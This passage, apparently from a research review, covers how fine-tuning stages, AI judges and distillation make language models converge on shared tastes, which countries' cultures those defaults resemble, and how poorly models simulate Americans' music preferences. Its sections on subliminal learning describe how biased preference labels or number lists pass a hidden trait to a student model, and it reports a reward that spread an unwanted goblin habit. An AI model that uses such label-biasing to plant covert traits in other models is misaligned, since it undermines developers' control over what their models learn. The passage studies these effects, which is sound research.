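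GPT-4o was the only judge for Tülu 3, so Parikh could compare Tülu 3's picks with those of its judge. In categories where GPT-4o recommends a different brand from the base model's favourite, he asked the model from each training stage to choose between the two. DPO moved the choice towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with a 90% interval from 2 to 14.

This is modest support, since Parikh had to query the current GPT-4o, not the August 2024 version that rated the data. A similar test on OLMo 3, with Qwen 3 32B in place of GPT-4o, found changes of −4 and +3 points, neither distinguishable from zero, though Qwen supplied only half of those preferred answers. Even with a more precise estimate, Tülu could move towards GPT-4o's brand for reasons unrelated to GPT-4o's ratings, because models mostly agree on which brands to recommend, and perhaps many buyer's guides often suggest the same ones. Training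 copies of one model on the same pairs, with labels from different judges and from people, would test the effect of the ratings directly.

Preference labels can carry a preference that appears in none of the answers being compared. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B continue lists of numbers, five times per list. A second copy acted as judge and was told that it loved a certain animal, such as cats. The researchers compared the probability the judge gave each continuation with and without this instruction. For each list, they labeled the continuation whose probability rose most with the instruction as better and the one whose probability rose least as worse.

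After DPO on these pairs, the first copy favoured cats more than a control model in multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal. When the researchers swapped the labels, it favoured cats less. The gap between the two versions was about eleven times as large with DPO (13.34) as with supervised fine-tuning (1.22), which trains only on the selected continuations. The effect was weaker for pandas.

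In that experiment, the judge and student were copies of one model, whereas GPT-4o and Tülu come from different developers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) comes closer to the Tülu case. It selects the ordinary preference pairs for which a biasing instruction most increases a teacher model's preference for the better answer over the worse one. DPO on these pairs also passed the trait to student models different from the teacher. In both experiments, however, researchers chose labels or pairs for their connection to the trait. GPT-4o rated Tülu's data for quality, so any brand preference it had would have left a much weaker signal in the data.

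### Preferences passed on through unrelated data

These experiments grew out of a 2025 study by Alex Cloud and colleagues on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. The researchers told a model to love cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the remaining replies, sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.

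The evidence suggests that subliminal learning works poorly. If it worked well between competitors' models, a company that trained its model on arithmetic from a rival's model could also import that model's preferences in films. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a Qwen model trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

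Transfer between model families looks even weaker. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests of whether a preference for cats, dogs or tigers carries over when Qwen is trained on numbers generated by OLMo, and OLMo on numbers generated by Qwen. Qwen's preference did not rise for any of the three animals, and OLMo's rose by little more than a point at most.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute part of this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found some transfer between small base models that differed in starting values, training text, size or design, and also when they trained all the parameters. The effects across models were small. Between the Pythia and OLMo families, only 14% of runs produced a stronger preference than every control run, and the median increase in those runs was 2.5 points. When teacher and student were the same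 Pythia model, 97% of runs did so, with a median increase of 35 points.

Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, which developers increasingly use. The student writes a text and, at every position, adjusts its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. This passed on preferences more consistently and with less training. But transfer dropped sharply when the researchers left animal names out of the comparison between the two models' probabilities. The transfer was therefore closer to ordinary copying than to a hidden signal, because most of the preference had passed through the probabilities the teacher gave to the names themselves, even though no animal appeared in the text.

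### Training on other models' answers

Ordinary copying is also the more plausible route at scale, because developers now take much of their fine-tuning data from other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the data for two versions of OLMo 3, a model from an American institute. The "Think" version, which reasons before answering, trained on about 2.3 million examples written by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The "Instruct" version then trained on about 2.2 million more, many of them from three generations of OpenAI's GPT. OLMo 3 can therefore pick up habits from both Chinese and American companies' models without anyone having chosen those habits.

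Researchers have traced a few shared habits to such data. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that Hamilton and Mimno linked the stories about Elias and the lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data. Parikh followed "serendipity" through the stages of OLMo 3.1 32B. The base model never gave the word in 199 attempts. After SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%, but its share fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word occurs in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but some of those show an invented random-word tool that returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. This is a correlation, and two smaller pipelines never produced the word at any stage, but it suggests how a model can learn a habit from a model-written example that its authors had no interest in teaching.

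Models used as judges can reinforce the copying. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that such judges favour student models trained on data from the judge or a closely related model, particularly on subjective questions. If a developer fine-tunes a model on GPT's answers and then has GPT rate the results, answers that resemble GPT's have an advantage at both steps. If several developers did this, their models would converge on GPT's preferences, though they would diverge if each developer relied on its own models instead.

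### Raters, rewards and the aim of good taste

Human raters can also produce a shared default, even if they disagree. If 60% of raters prefer one of two jokes, that joke earns only a slightly higher reward, but the strength of the drift penalty, β, determines how much the difference affects the model. Suppose the two jokes were equally likely before training. With β = 1, the trained model tells the popular one 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the popular joke's odds by (60/40)^10, or about 58, and the model tells it 98% of the time.

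The same arithmetic makes the choice of raters important. If the proportions in the pool were reversed, the other joke would reach 98%. A guideline that changed the minds of a fifth of the raters would have the same effect as recruiting different people. Hiring more raters from the same pool would only measure the majority more precisely. Two companies with similar pools or guidelines could therefore train models that give the same answer to a question on which their raters were almost evenly divided.

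A reward can also create a habit that hardly anyone wanted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. In ChatGPT, use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company had used a reward for playful language to train its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality on request. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

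The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of goblins without the Nerdy prompt grew at nearly the same relative rate as mentions with it. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which rewarded answers become examples for later training. This account relies on the company's own records, not a controlled experiment. Still, as in the brand results, training on one kind of request changed the model's preferences on others. The goblins made OpenAI's models more distinctive, though. For rewards to produce a default shared across companies, the companies would have to reward similar things or train on each other's answers.

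Companies may well reward similar things when they deliberately pursue good taste. In Axios' *AI's taste test*, Anthropic calls its Claude Opus 4.7 "more tasteful and creative" in professional tasks, such as designing interfaces and slides. A spokesperson said its work comes closer to "what an experienced practitioner in that domain would consider great work". The claim is about documents and designs, not films or running shoes, and Anthropic doesn't say how it trains for this kind of taste. But like the brands that models pick, the standard reflects the taste of experts rather than the general public. Meeting it also doesn't require unusual answers, since Opus 4.7 had the second most conformist score of the 105 models in Parikh's census.

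### Why studies disagree about the decisive stage

Parikh's two studies seem to conflict, since the brand study points to DPO and the census to SFT. For the census, he gave the same 96 one-word requests to each stage of three pipelines and measured the surprisal of the answers relative to those of the 105 models. Lower surprisal means more conventional answers.

| Surprisal in bits | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
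|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

Part of the fall at SFT reflects the models learning to answer at all. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities of about six common answers in each category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and SFT did not raise that share. This agrees with Fortier and colleagues' view that fine-tuning mostly brings out favourites from pretraining.

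Karouzos and colleagues measured how much a single model's answers vary. They sampled 16 answers to each request in 15 tasks, from summaries to stories, and calculated the average embedding distance between them.

| Share of the base model's variety | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its broader set of examples raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. DPO then removed most of that gain. Think had little variety left for DPO to remove. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the sources of the data influence when the loss happens, and they advise developers to draw examples from more than one or two models. But the two versions end up with nearly the same variety, so drawing on more models may only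 delay the loss. Versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of its variety.

A model's answers can lose variety at one stage of training, and its most common answer can change at another. Suppose a base model, asked to choose a drink, answers tea 50% of the time, coffee 30% and cocoa 20%. After SFT, it answers tea 80%, coffee 10% and cocoa 10%. DPO then swaps the percentages for tea and coffee. The chance that two of the model's answers match rises from 38% to 66% at SFT and stays there after DPO. A researcher who measured only variety would attribute the whole change to SFT, while one who tracked the most common answer would find that it changed at DPO.

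| Study | What it measured | Stage with the largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Parikh, census | How closely one-word answers match other models' | SFT |
| Zhang and colleagues | Variety in one model's poems | SFT, then DPO |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Variety in one model's answers to 15 tasks | SFT for Think, DPO for Instruct |
| Parikh, brands | Which of two brands a model prefers | DPO |

The wording of the request also matters. The census asked models to name things, which calls for a typical example, whereas the brand study asked for a judgement. Preference pairs train judgement, so DPO would plausibly affect the second kind of request more, though OLMo 3.1 32B's direct recommendations had already changed considerably at SFT. Other work finds that variety is lost mainly at DPO, including a study by Mingyi Liu that Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite. In that study, for 40% to 79% of the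 questions in a truthfulness test, all sampled answers had the same meaning after the full training. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that the content of longer answers from two pipelines became more similar at DPO.

Some of the lost variety was worth losing, since a base model's answers in mathematics and programming vary partly because many are wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the fall in variety remained on one programming test, compared with 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. Stories have no correct answer, and their variety across 16 attempts fell from the equivalent of about seven distinct stories to fewer than three. GPT-4.1 mini rated the stories written after training above the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but it may have the same preferences that the training instilled. In the Think version, variety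 fell most, by 78% and 79%, in conversations about contested topics and on questions that invite common misconceptions.

All three pipelines with public intermediate stages come from the Allen Institute, so the order of events may differ at the large companies. DeepSeek's releases offer a partial check. According to the company's documentation, its V3-0324 and V3.2 models share a pretrained model and differ only in their later training. V3-0324, which learned from the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model, scored 1.61 bits in the census and gave eight identical answers in 35 of 96 categories. V3.2, whose training history also includes model-written reasoning, scored 3.23 bits and gave eight identical answers in only 7. About two thirds of the gap in surprisal disappears at temperature 0, so the later training mainly spread V3.2's answers more widely. The two models' most common answers still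 differ in 40 categories, however.

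## Which countries' cultures the default resembles

Developers in different countries train their models on overlapping text, and sometimes on answers from each other's models, so the models may share a default that is closer to some countries' cultures than to others. Researchers have used survey questions, choices between pieces of advice, and free writing to find which countries are closest to that default, and the results differ by method.

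### Placing a model on a map of countries

The World Values Survey asks people in about 120 countries the same questions. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew a cultural map from ten of the questions, on subjects such as trust, God, national pride and abortion. One axis runs from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and political participation. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

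To place a model on the map, researchers ask it the ten questions many times and average its answers. They then treat the model as one more country, standardising each answer against the countries' averages and combining the ten results using weights that capture the largest differences between countries. The distance between a model at (x₁, y₁) and a country at (x₂, y₂) is √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²).

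The first studies of this kind tested OpenAI's models. Mohammad Atari and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT's answers most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues found that five GPT models gave answers similar to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise in English with twelve models from American, French, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. The ten models they could place, including four Chinese ones, all fell in the self-expressive half of the map. Their average position was only 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues had found, but individual models were far more scattered. GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18) and the smaller GPT-4o mini at (6.05, −1.72), about 3 units apart.

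Of the other two models, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer whether homosexuality or abortion was justifiable, and the Arabic-focused AceGPT refused to answer about national pride. These questions help separate countries on the map, so the refusals remove some of the most useful data.

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people from the two countries. They used 19 survey questions about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified, and a 36-item questionnaire about moral concerns. They standardised each respondent's ratings and measured similarity by the cosine between two sets of ratings. Ratings of 9, 5 and 1 for three actions are therefore a perfect match for ratings of 6, 5 and 4, because the gaps between them are in the same proportion.

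The models resembled Americans more than Chinese people on both questionnaires. On the survey questions, their average similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than to Chinese people, and whether the developer was Chinese changed that gap by only 0.03. Asking in Chinese instead of English narrowed the gap by about 0.08, as did telling the model that it was Chinese instead of American. Models and Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese participants were, and less accepting of corporal punishment and false benefit claims. Questions on these topics contributed most to the gap.

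This design includes only two countries. A model that answered like the average Swede would probably also come out as more American than Chinese.

In that study, language and a stated nationality had about equal effects, but *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that nationality mattered more. Naming the user's country strongly moved all three models tested towards collectivist values. Also writing in that country's language moved Claude further towards them, but appeared to move Gemini away from them.

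### What unstable answers do to these conclusions

Nguyen and Ahmad also tested whether the answers are steady enough to interpret. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers to ten repetitions of one prompt, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the instructions, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. If these are 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, the ratio is 1.2, so the noise is larger than the typical difference between models.

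The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 model-question combinations (42%). Changing the tone of the instructions moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units, as far as some countries are from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

However, σ_culture measures how much models differ from one another, not from people. If all models gave nearly the same answer, the ratio would be high even if that answer were far from any given country's. High ratios therefore undermine claims that one model is more German or more Japanese than another, but they cast less doubt on the claim that models as a group lean towards self-expression. On average, friendly and combative instructions moved models further towards self-expression.

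Even a model's stable answers may not reflect anything like a person's values. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Meyer and colleagues that gave 56 models questionnaires containing items with opposite meanings. People who agreed with an item tended to disagree with its opposite (correlations between −0.69 and −0.82), while models that agreed with an item tended to agree with its opposite too (correlations between +0.61 and +0.81). *GYROval* also cites a comparison of models' questionnaire answers with their free-text responses to concrete situations. Across 14 models, the median correlation between the values expressed in the answers and in the responses was 0.04. A model's survey answers may therefore reveal little about the advice it gives.

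### What models choose

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) tested which advice 17 models chose in 2,182 dilemmas about family, work, education and other parts of life. Each dilemma came with ten unlabelled answers, one for each group of countries in GLOBE, an international study of cultural values and practices. Random choice would select each group's answer 10% of the time.

| Group of countries | Average share of choices |
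|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2% |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% |
| English-speaking countries | 11.3% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6% |

Every model chose the Nordic answer most often, from 16.1% of the time for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models chose the answers meant to represent English-speaking countries barely more often than they would have by chance.

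OpenAI's o3 wrote all the answers from descriptions of each group's values. Reviewers checked that each answer would seem reasonable in its region, but nobody asked Swedes or Kenyans which answer they would choose. The result shows a preference for the egalitarian, consensus-seeking advice that o3 associates with Nordic countries, but people elsewhere might choose that advice too.

### What models write

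Free writing looks much more Anglophone. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of small Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*. They first had the models process 4,334 statements about the cultures of 22 countries. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into interpretable features, to record which features each statement activated. One feature, for example, responded to olives and olive oil.

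The researchers kept the features that best predicted the country, averaged them into a profile for each country, and subtracted the average profile from each. They then gave the models writing prompts that mentioned no country and used cosine similarity to find the profile closest to each answer. The United States was closest for 33.1% of answers and the United Kingdom for 26.9%, together 60%. If all 22 labels were equally likely, these two would account for about 9%.

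The list of countries limits what this can show. Seven of the 22 labels are English-speaking places, with England and Scotland listed alongside the United Kingdom, and no Nordic country appears. The method also assigns a closest country to every answer, even one with hardly any national content.

Models can give different results when they write advice than when they choose between options, even for the same situations. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,261 situations built from published descriptions of customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped birthday present. The documented Indonesian custom is to set it aside and open it later. Models either chose between two options or wrote their own advice, and two other models judged whether the written advice matched the custom. The table covers prompts that named no country and shows how much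 more often the models matched the customs of five English-speaking countries than those of the other 70.

| Model | Gap when writing | Gap when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 21.8 points | 7.9 points |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 26.3 points | −1.4 points |
| Qwen 3.5 27B (Alibaba) | 23.6 points | 11.2 points |

Multiple-choice tests can hide most of the Anglophone default, because a model may pick good advice for Jakarta from a list but write advice suited to Chicago when given no options. The Chinese model's default is as Anglophone as those of the two American models.

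Naming the country reduced the writing gap to between 7 and 9 points, so the models have learned many customs that they don't use by default. Naming the United States changed their internal state less than naming any other country did, as one would expect if an American setting were already their default. But the models also follow false information about a country. When the prompt stated the opposite of the real custom, only 16% to 43% of the written advice matched the real custom, a smaller share than when the prompt gave no cultural information. When Arif and colleagues blocked Llama and Gemma from processing the false statement, the models returned to the right advice in 86% to 89% of the cases where they had learned the custom. People outside the English-speaking countries therefore have to supply context that others can leave out, and a mistake in that context can override what the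 model has learned.

All these prompts were in English, which may suggest an English-speaking user, so some of the Anglophone gap could come from a reasonable guess about who is asking.

The default also varies by subject. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, had Gemini 3 Flash write 20 metaphors about each of five concepts for each of five countries, and another 20 with no country named. They compared the sets' average embeddings.

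| Concept | Default closer to the US than to | Default closer to this country than to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Time | India, Brazil | none |
| Death | China, India, Brazil | none |
| Success | none | Japan |
| Family | none | none |
| Freedom | India | Brazil |

The other 12 of the 20 comparisons showed no significant difference. The results for success and freedom are the weakest, with p-values only below 0.05, which about one comparison in 20 would reach by chance. This leaves fairly good evidence of an American default for time and death in one model. However, the distances are to the model's own portrayal of each country. For death in India, 17 of the 20 metaphors described a clay pot breaking and the air inside rejoining the sky, an image from Hindu philosophy. Indians asked for a metaphor would surely vary more.

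### Models built in China, India, the Gulf and Europe

Researchers disagree about whether Chinese models have a Chinese default. Several studies compare models with countries on psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) found that none of eight leading models, two of them Chinese, aligned strongly with China. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 was closer to the United States than to China under all six combinations of prompt language and cultural instructions.

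*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on models' responses to debate statements. Its two Chinese models, taken together, reflected Chinese values, but only Qwen did so on every dimension. DeepSeek scored low on acceptance of hierarchy, as the American models did. Two models that differ this much are weak evidence for a national default. A model's home country may still have a slight influence that questionnaires miss. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) describes work by Karinshak and colleagues in which Chinese and American models' open-ended answers reflected some of their home countries' values.

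Differences among one country's models can also be larger than differences between countries. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 dilemmas in which one option was more traditional or obedient and the other more secular or independent. They kept each dilemma's options in a fixed order, usually with the secular or independent one second. American models chose the second option between 55% of the time (Perplexity's Sonar Pro) and 84% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). All the Chinese, Russian and French models fell within that range. Some models may simply favour the second option, but that wouldn't explain why national origin made so little difference.

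The evidence from India is clearer. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, placed six models built for Indian users on the values map. With ordinary English prompts, all six were further from India than the United States is. The researchers also used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ, and calculated each model's tilt:

tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) / (1 − similarity between India and the US).

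Sarvam-M, one of the strongest Indian models, had an average tilt of −0.22, which means its answers were closer to American opinion than to Indian opinion. A model would get this score if, for example, its answers had a similarity of 0.40 with India's and 0.51 with the United States', and the two countries' answers had a similarity of 0.5 with each other. Sarvam-M leaned further towards American opinion than the Mistral model its Indian developer had built it from. None of the Indian models leaned significantly towards India when asked in English, and prompting in Hindi produced only small shifts.

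One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indians, 30% answered "very good" and 17% "very bad"; among Americans, 4% answered "very good" and 63% "very bad". Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%. Its answers were closer to American opinion than to Indian opinion, but far more uniform than either public's.

Indian training did not reliably add knowledge of Indian customs either. Sarvam-M answered 79% of questions about them correctly, compared with 81% for the Mistral model. Most of the Indian models are small, so a large model trained from the start on Indian text might do better.

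The best evidence for a distinct regional default comes from the Gulf. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) had annotators rate how well answers suited Arab culture. Qatar's Fanar 2.0 scored 3.83, level with Gemini at 3.84 and ahead of GPT-5 at 3.55. Annotators blamed a secular or Western framing for 28% of Gemini's low-scoring answers and 33% of GPT-5's, but only 6% of Fanar's. Fanar lost marks for religious errors such as misquoted verses. On vice and prohibited behaviour, it scored 3.77 and GPT-5 only 2.49. Not every Gulf model scored as well as Fanar. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM scored 3.47 and the Emirati model Jais 3.06, both below GPT-5.

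There is little evidence on European models beyond those of the French company Mistral. Its 7B model had the same self-expression score as GPT-4o on the values map, and Mistral Large did not align strongly with any of the six countries in *The American Ghost in the Machine*. Neither result suggests a distinctively French default.

### Why "Western" is too coarse

The label "Western" covers results that resemble different countries' cultures. A model could suggest a baby shower, an American custom, and also advise the parents to divide their leave equally, which is closer to a Nordic ideal. Americans are much more religious than Swedes, so a model that gives little importance to God differs from the average American as well as the average Egyptian.

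Other regional labels have the same weakness. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) argues that the idea of a single Arab culture marginalises regional differences. In the dataset behind *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026), preferred answers about alcohol range from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya to fairly liberal norms in Lebanon. In the same dataset, holding hands in public is acceptable in Tunisian cities but discouraged in Egypt and Syria.

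Even a single country's average can describe its people poorly. On the moral questionnaire that Haslett and colleagues used, the average Chinese ratings were slightly closer to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese people's. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and found that leaving out some demographic groups changed the estimate of a country's values. People's answers to abstract questionnaires also only weakly predicted which values they put first in concrete situations, so people, like models, show a gap between surveys and behaviour.

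National averages also mix social classes. Suppose graduates make up 40% of country A and 20% of country B, and people rate how justifiable divorce is from 1 to 10. Graduates average 8 in A and 7 in B, and everyone else averages 5 in A and 3 in B. The national averages are then 6.2 and 3.8. A survey comparison would match a model that answers 7.5 to country A, even though its answer is only 0.5 points from the average for B's graduates and 2.5 from the average for A's non-graduates. Nguyen and Ahmad cite earlier research that found models' opinions closest to those of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people, so some of the apparent American default could reflect social class rather than country. Separating the effects of class and country would require comparing models with people at each level of education in every country.

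The models' taste in films is hardly American, though it may well be that of an educated class. In Jee and Shaw's study, models favoured obscure acclaimed films, mostly in languages other than English, over hits that were mostly in English.

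## How well a model can take on another person's taste

A shared default would matter less if a model could set it aside once it had information about the user. Steerable pluralism, a form of pluralistic alignment in which a model takes on whatever perspective the user requests, depends on this ability. Researchers test it with silicon samples. They have a model answer survey questions as a particular real respondent, then compare its answers with that person's.

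### Simulated music listeners

In the 2012 Survey of Public Participation in the Arts, Americans reported which of 17 kinds of music they liked. In 2026, researchers in the sociology of culture gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek seven facts about each respondent: age, sex, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education, household income, and whether the person lived in an urban or rural area. They ran the survey 60 times with the models, producing 554,940 simulated respondents, half of them from OpenAI's models.

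The study tested three kinds of fidelity. Ecological fidelity means the right share of people like each genre. Relational fidelity means the same genres go together as in real life. Positional fidelity means tastes vary with age, class, gender and race as they do in real life.

The simulated people liked far too much. The table shows the percentage who liked selected genres.

| Genre | Real people | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
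|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic rock | 51 | 96 | 95 | 99 |
| Gospel | 26 | 86 | 89 | 76 |
| Folk | 19 | 82 | 61 | 45 |
| Blues | 31 | 74 | 92 | 58 |
| Classical | 28 | 56 | 54 | 47 |
| Hip-hop | 19 | 18 | 19 | 24 |
| Opera | 10 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Average of all 17 | 24 | 46 | 46 | 40 |

By the usual measure of omnivorousness, real Americans liked about 4 of the 17 genres, and the simulated ones liked 7 or 8. The excess was 20 to 32 points for genres that rarely reach the charts and 9 to 13 points for the others. Only reggae, Latin music and a category for Asian, African and Middle Eastern music were too low for all three companies, by at most 9 points. American tastes have changed since 2012, but hardly enough to explain simulations in which three quarters of people like gospel.

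### Genres that go together

The researchers used Cramér's V to measure how strongly two genres are linked. For two yes-or-no answers from n people, V = √(χ²/n), where χ² measures how far the counts are from those expected by chance. Suppose that 50 of 100 people like country and 50 like bluegrass. If 25 people like both, the number expected by chance, V is 0. If 40 like both, V is 0.6, and if 50 like both, V is 1.

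Across all 136 pairs of genres, the average V was almost the same for simulated people (0.25) as for real ones (0.26). But the strongly linked pairs differed between the two groups, and the correlation between the two sets of values was only 0.06.

| Pair of genres | V, real people | V, simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Country and bluegrass | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Hip-hop and bluegrass | 0.07 | 0.61 |
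| Electronic and gospel | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Classical and opera | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Blues and classic rock | 0.40 | 0.04 |

V measures the strength of a link but not its direction, which for hip-hop and bluegrass can be worked out from the percentages. About 20% of simulated people liked hip-hop and 67% liked bluegrass, so V could not exceed about 0.36 if hip-hop fans were more likely than others to like bluegrass. V was 0.61, so they must have been less likely to like it. Roughly 9% of simulated hip-hop fans liked bluegrass, compared with 81% of everyone else. This divide hardly exists among real listeners.

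Some real links between tastes disappeared partly because the simulated people liked too many genres. When 97% of them like classic rock, few are left who could dislike both classic rock and blues. Even with the greatest possible overlap, V for that pair would have been only about 0.32.

### Taste by age, class, gender and race

To test positional fidelity, the researchers predicted liking for each genre from age, income, gender, race, education and urban residence, then compared the results for real and simulated people. The table shows differences in percentage points, with the other characteristics held constant.

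| Difference in liking | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Broadway musicals, women minus men | +10.7 | +56.0 |
| Country, women minus men | +5.4 | +0.8 |
| Bluegrass, white minus non-white | +12.2 | +49.9 |
| Reggae, white minus non-white | −3.9 | −40.4 |
| Pop, white minus non-white | +7.5 | −16.5 |
| Gospel, white minus non-white | −12.9 | −6.1 |

Several of these errors are caricatures that turn a real but modest difference into an enormous one. For pop, the models reversed the direction of the difference. They also nearly erased women's greater liking for country, a difference that goes against the stereotype, and halved the racial difference for gospel.

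The models made similar errors with age. In 12 of the 17 genres, simulated taste leaned younger than real taste, and the models exaggerated younger people's preference for alternative rock roughly twentyfold. They made blues and gospel fans too old, but got the ages of country and bluegrass fans about right.

The models recreated a class hierarchy in musical taste that the survey no longer shows. Income was linked to liking classical music, jazz and opera among simulated respondents, but had no clear link with any of the three among real ones. If the researchers used natural logarithms of income, doubling a person's income raised the chance of liking classical music by about 7 points in the simulations and 0.4 points in the survey. The researchers compare the simulated pattern with the high and low culture of the mid-twentieth century. However, they measured class by income and used education,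 which is closer to cultural capital, only as a control.

### Why the usual bias does not explain the errors

A common explanation for such errors is that models know Western, educated and wealthy people best because those people write more of the training text. Within the United States, poorer, less educated and non-white respondents should then be the hardest to simulate. To test this, the researchers compared the genres each real person liked with those the simulated counterpart liked, using the Jaccard distance:

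distance = 1 − (genres both like / genres either likes).

If a woman likes jazz, blues and opera, and her counterpart likes jazz, blues, folk and gospel, they share two of the five genres, so the distance between them is 0.6.

The distance was greater for wealthier people, and it rose by 0.01 with each additional year of education. White respondents were also harder to simulate than others, by 0.02. Only gender fitted the usual explanation, since women were harder to simulate than men.

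The evidence is stronger for income and education than for race. White respondents were easier to simulate for genres that appear in the charts, by 0.06, but harder for other genres, by 0.09, a reversal that the overall figure doesn't show. All the characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation in distance, so they barely predict who is hard to simulate. The test also compared only Americans, and the models might do worse with listeners in Lagos or Jakarta.

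The researchers offer two other explanations, which their design can't test. Training on human ratings may reward agreeableness, so that a model asked whether someone likes folk music tends to answer yes. The training text also contains many statements about culture, such as that opera is for the elite and hip-hop for the young, but little about which combinations of music ordinary people play at home.

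### Class stereotypes without accurate tastes

Chatbots also describe tastes that differ by class when they play different characters. In *The sociocultural roots of artificial conversations*, Rama and Airoldi (2025) conducted 39 interviews with ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika, a companion chatbot. They asked the chatbots to play highly skilled professionals, blue-collar workers, humanities professors, construction workers, computer scientists and hairdressers. The lifestyles and tastes the chatbots described varied systematically with occupation. Rama and Airoldi interpret this as a kind of habitus, Bourdieu's term for the lasting dispositions people acquire from their social position, and trace part of it to the chatbots' design. But the characters were fictional, so the patterns could be accurate or merely stereotyped.

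A model can get the direction of a class difference right and still portray both classes badly. Suppose that 60% of professors and 40% of hairdressers like jazz. A model that reproduced these proportions would make a random 60% of its professors and 40% of its hairdressers like jazz, and its answer would match the real person's 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that made every professor like jazz and every hairdresser dislike it would be right 60% of the time, the best possible score from occupation alone, but it would widen the gap between the two groups from 20 points to 100.

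Giving the most likely answer every time could also explain why nearly all the simulated Americans liked classic rock, when just over half of real Americans do. It can't explain the result for gospel, which most people in the survey didn't like, so the models must also have been wrong about the typical answer there.

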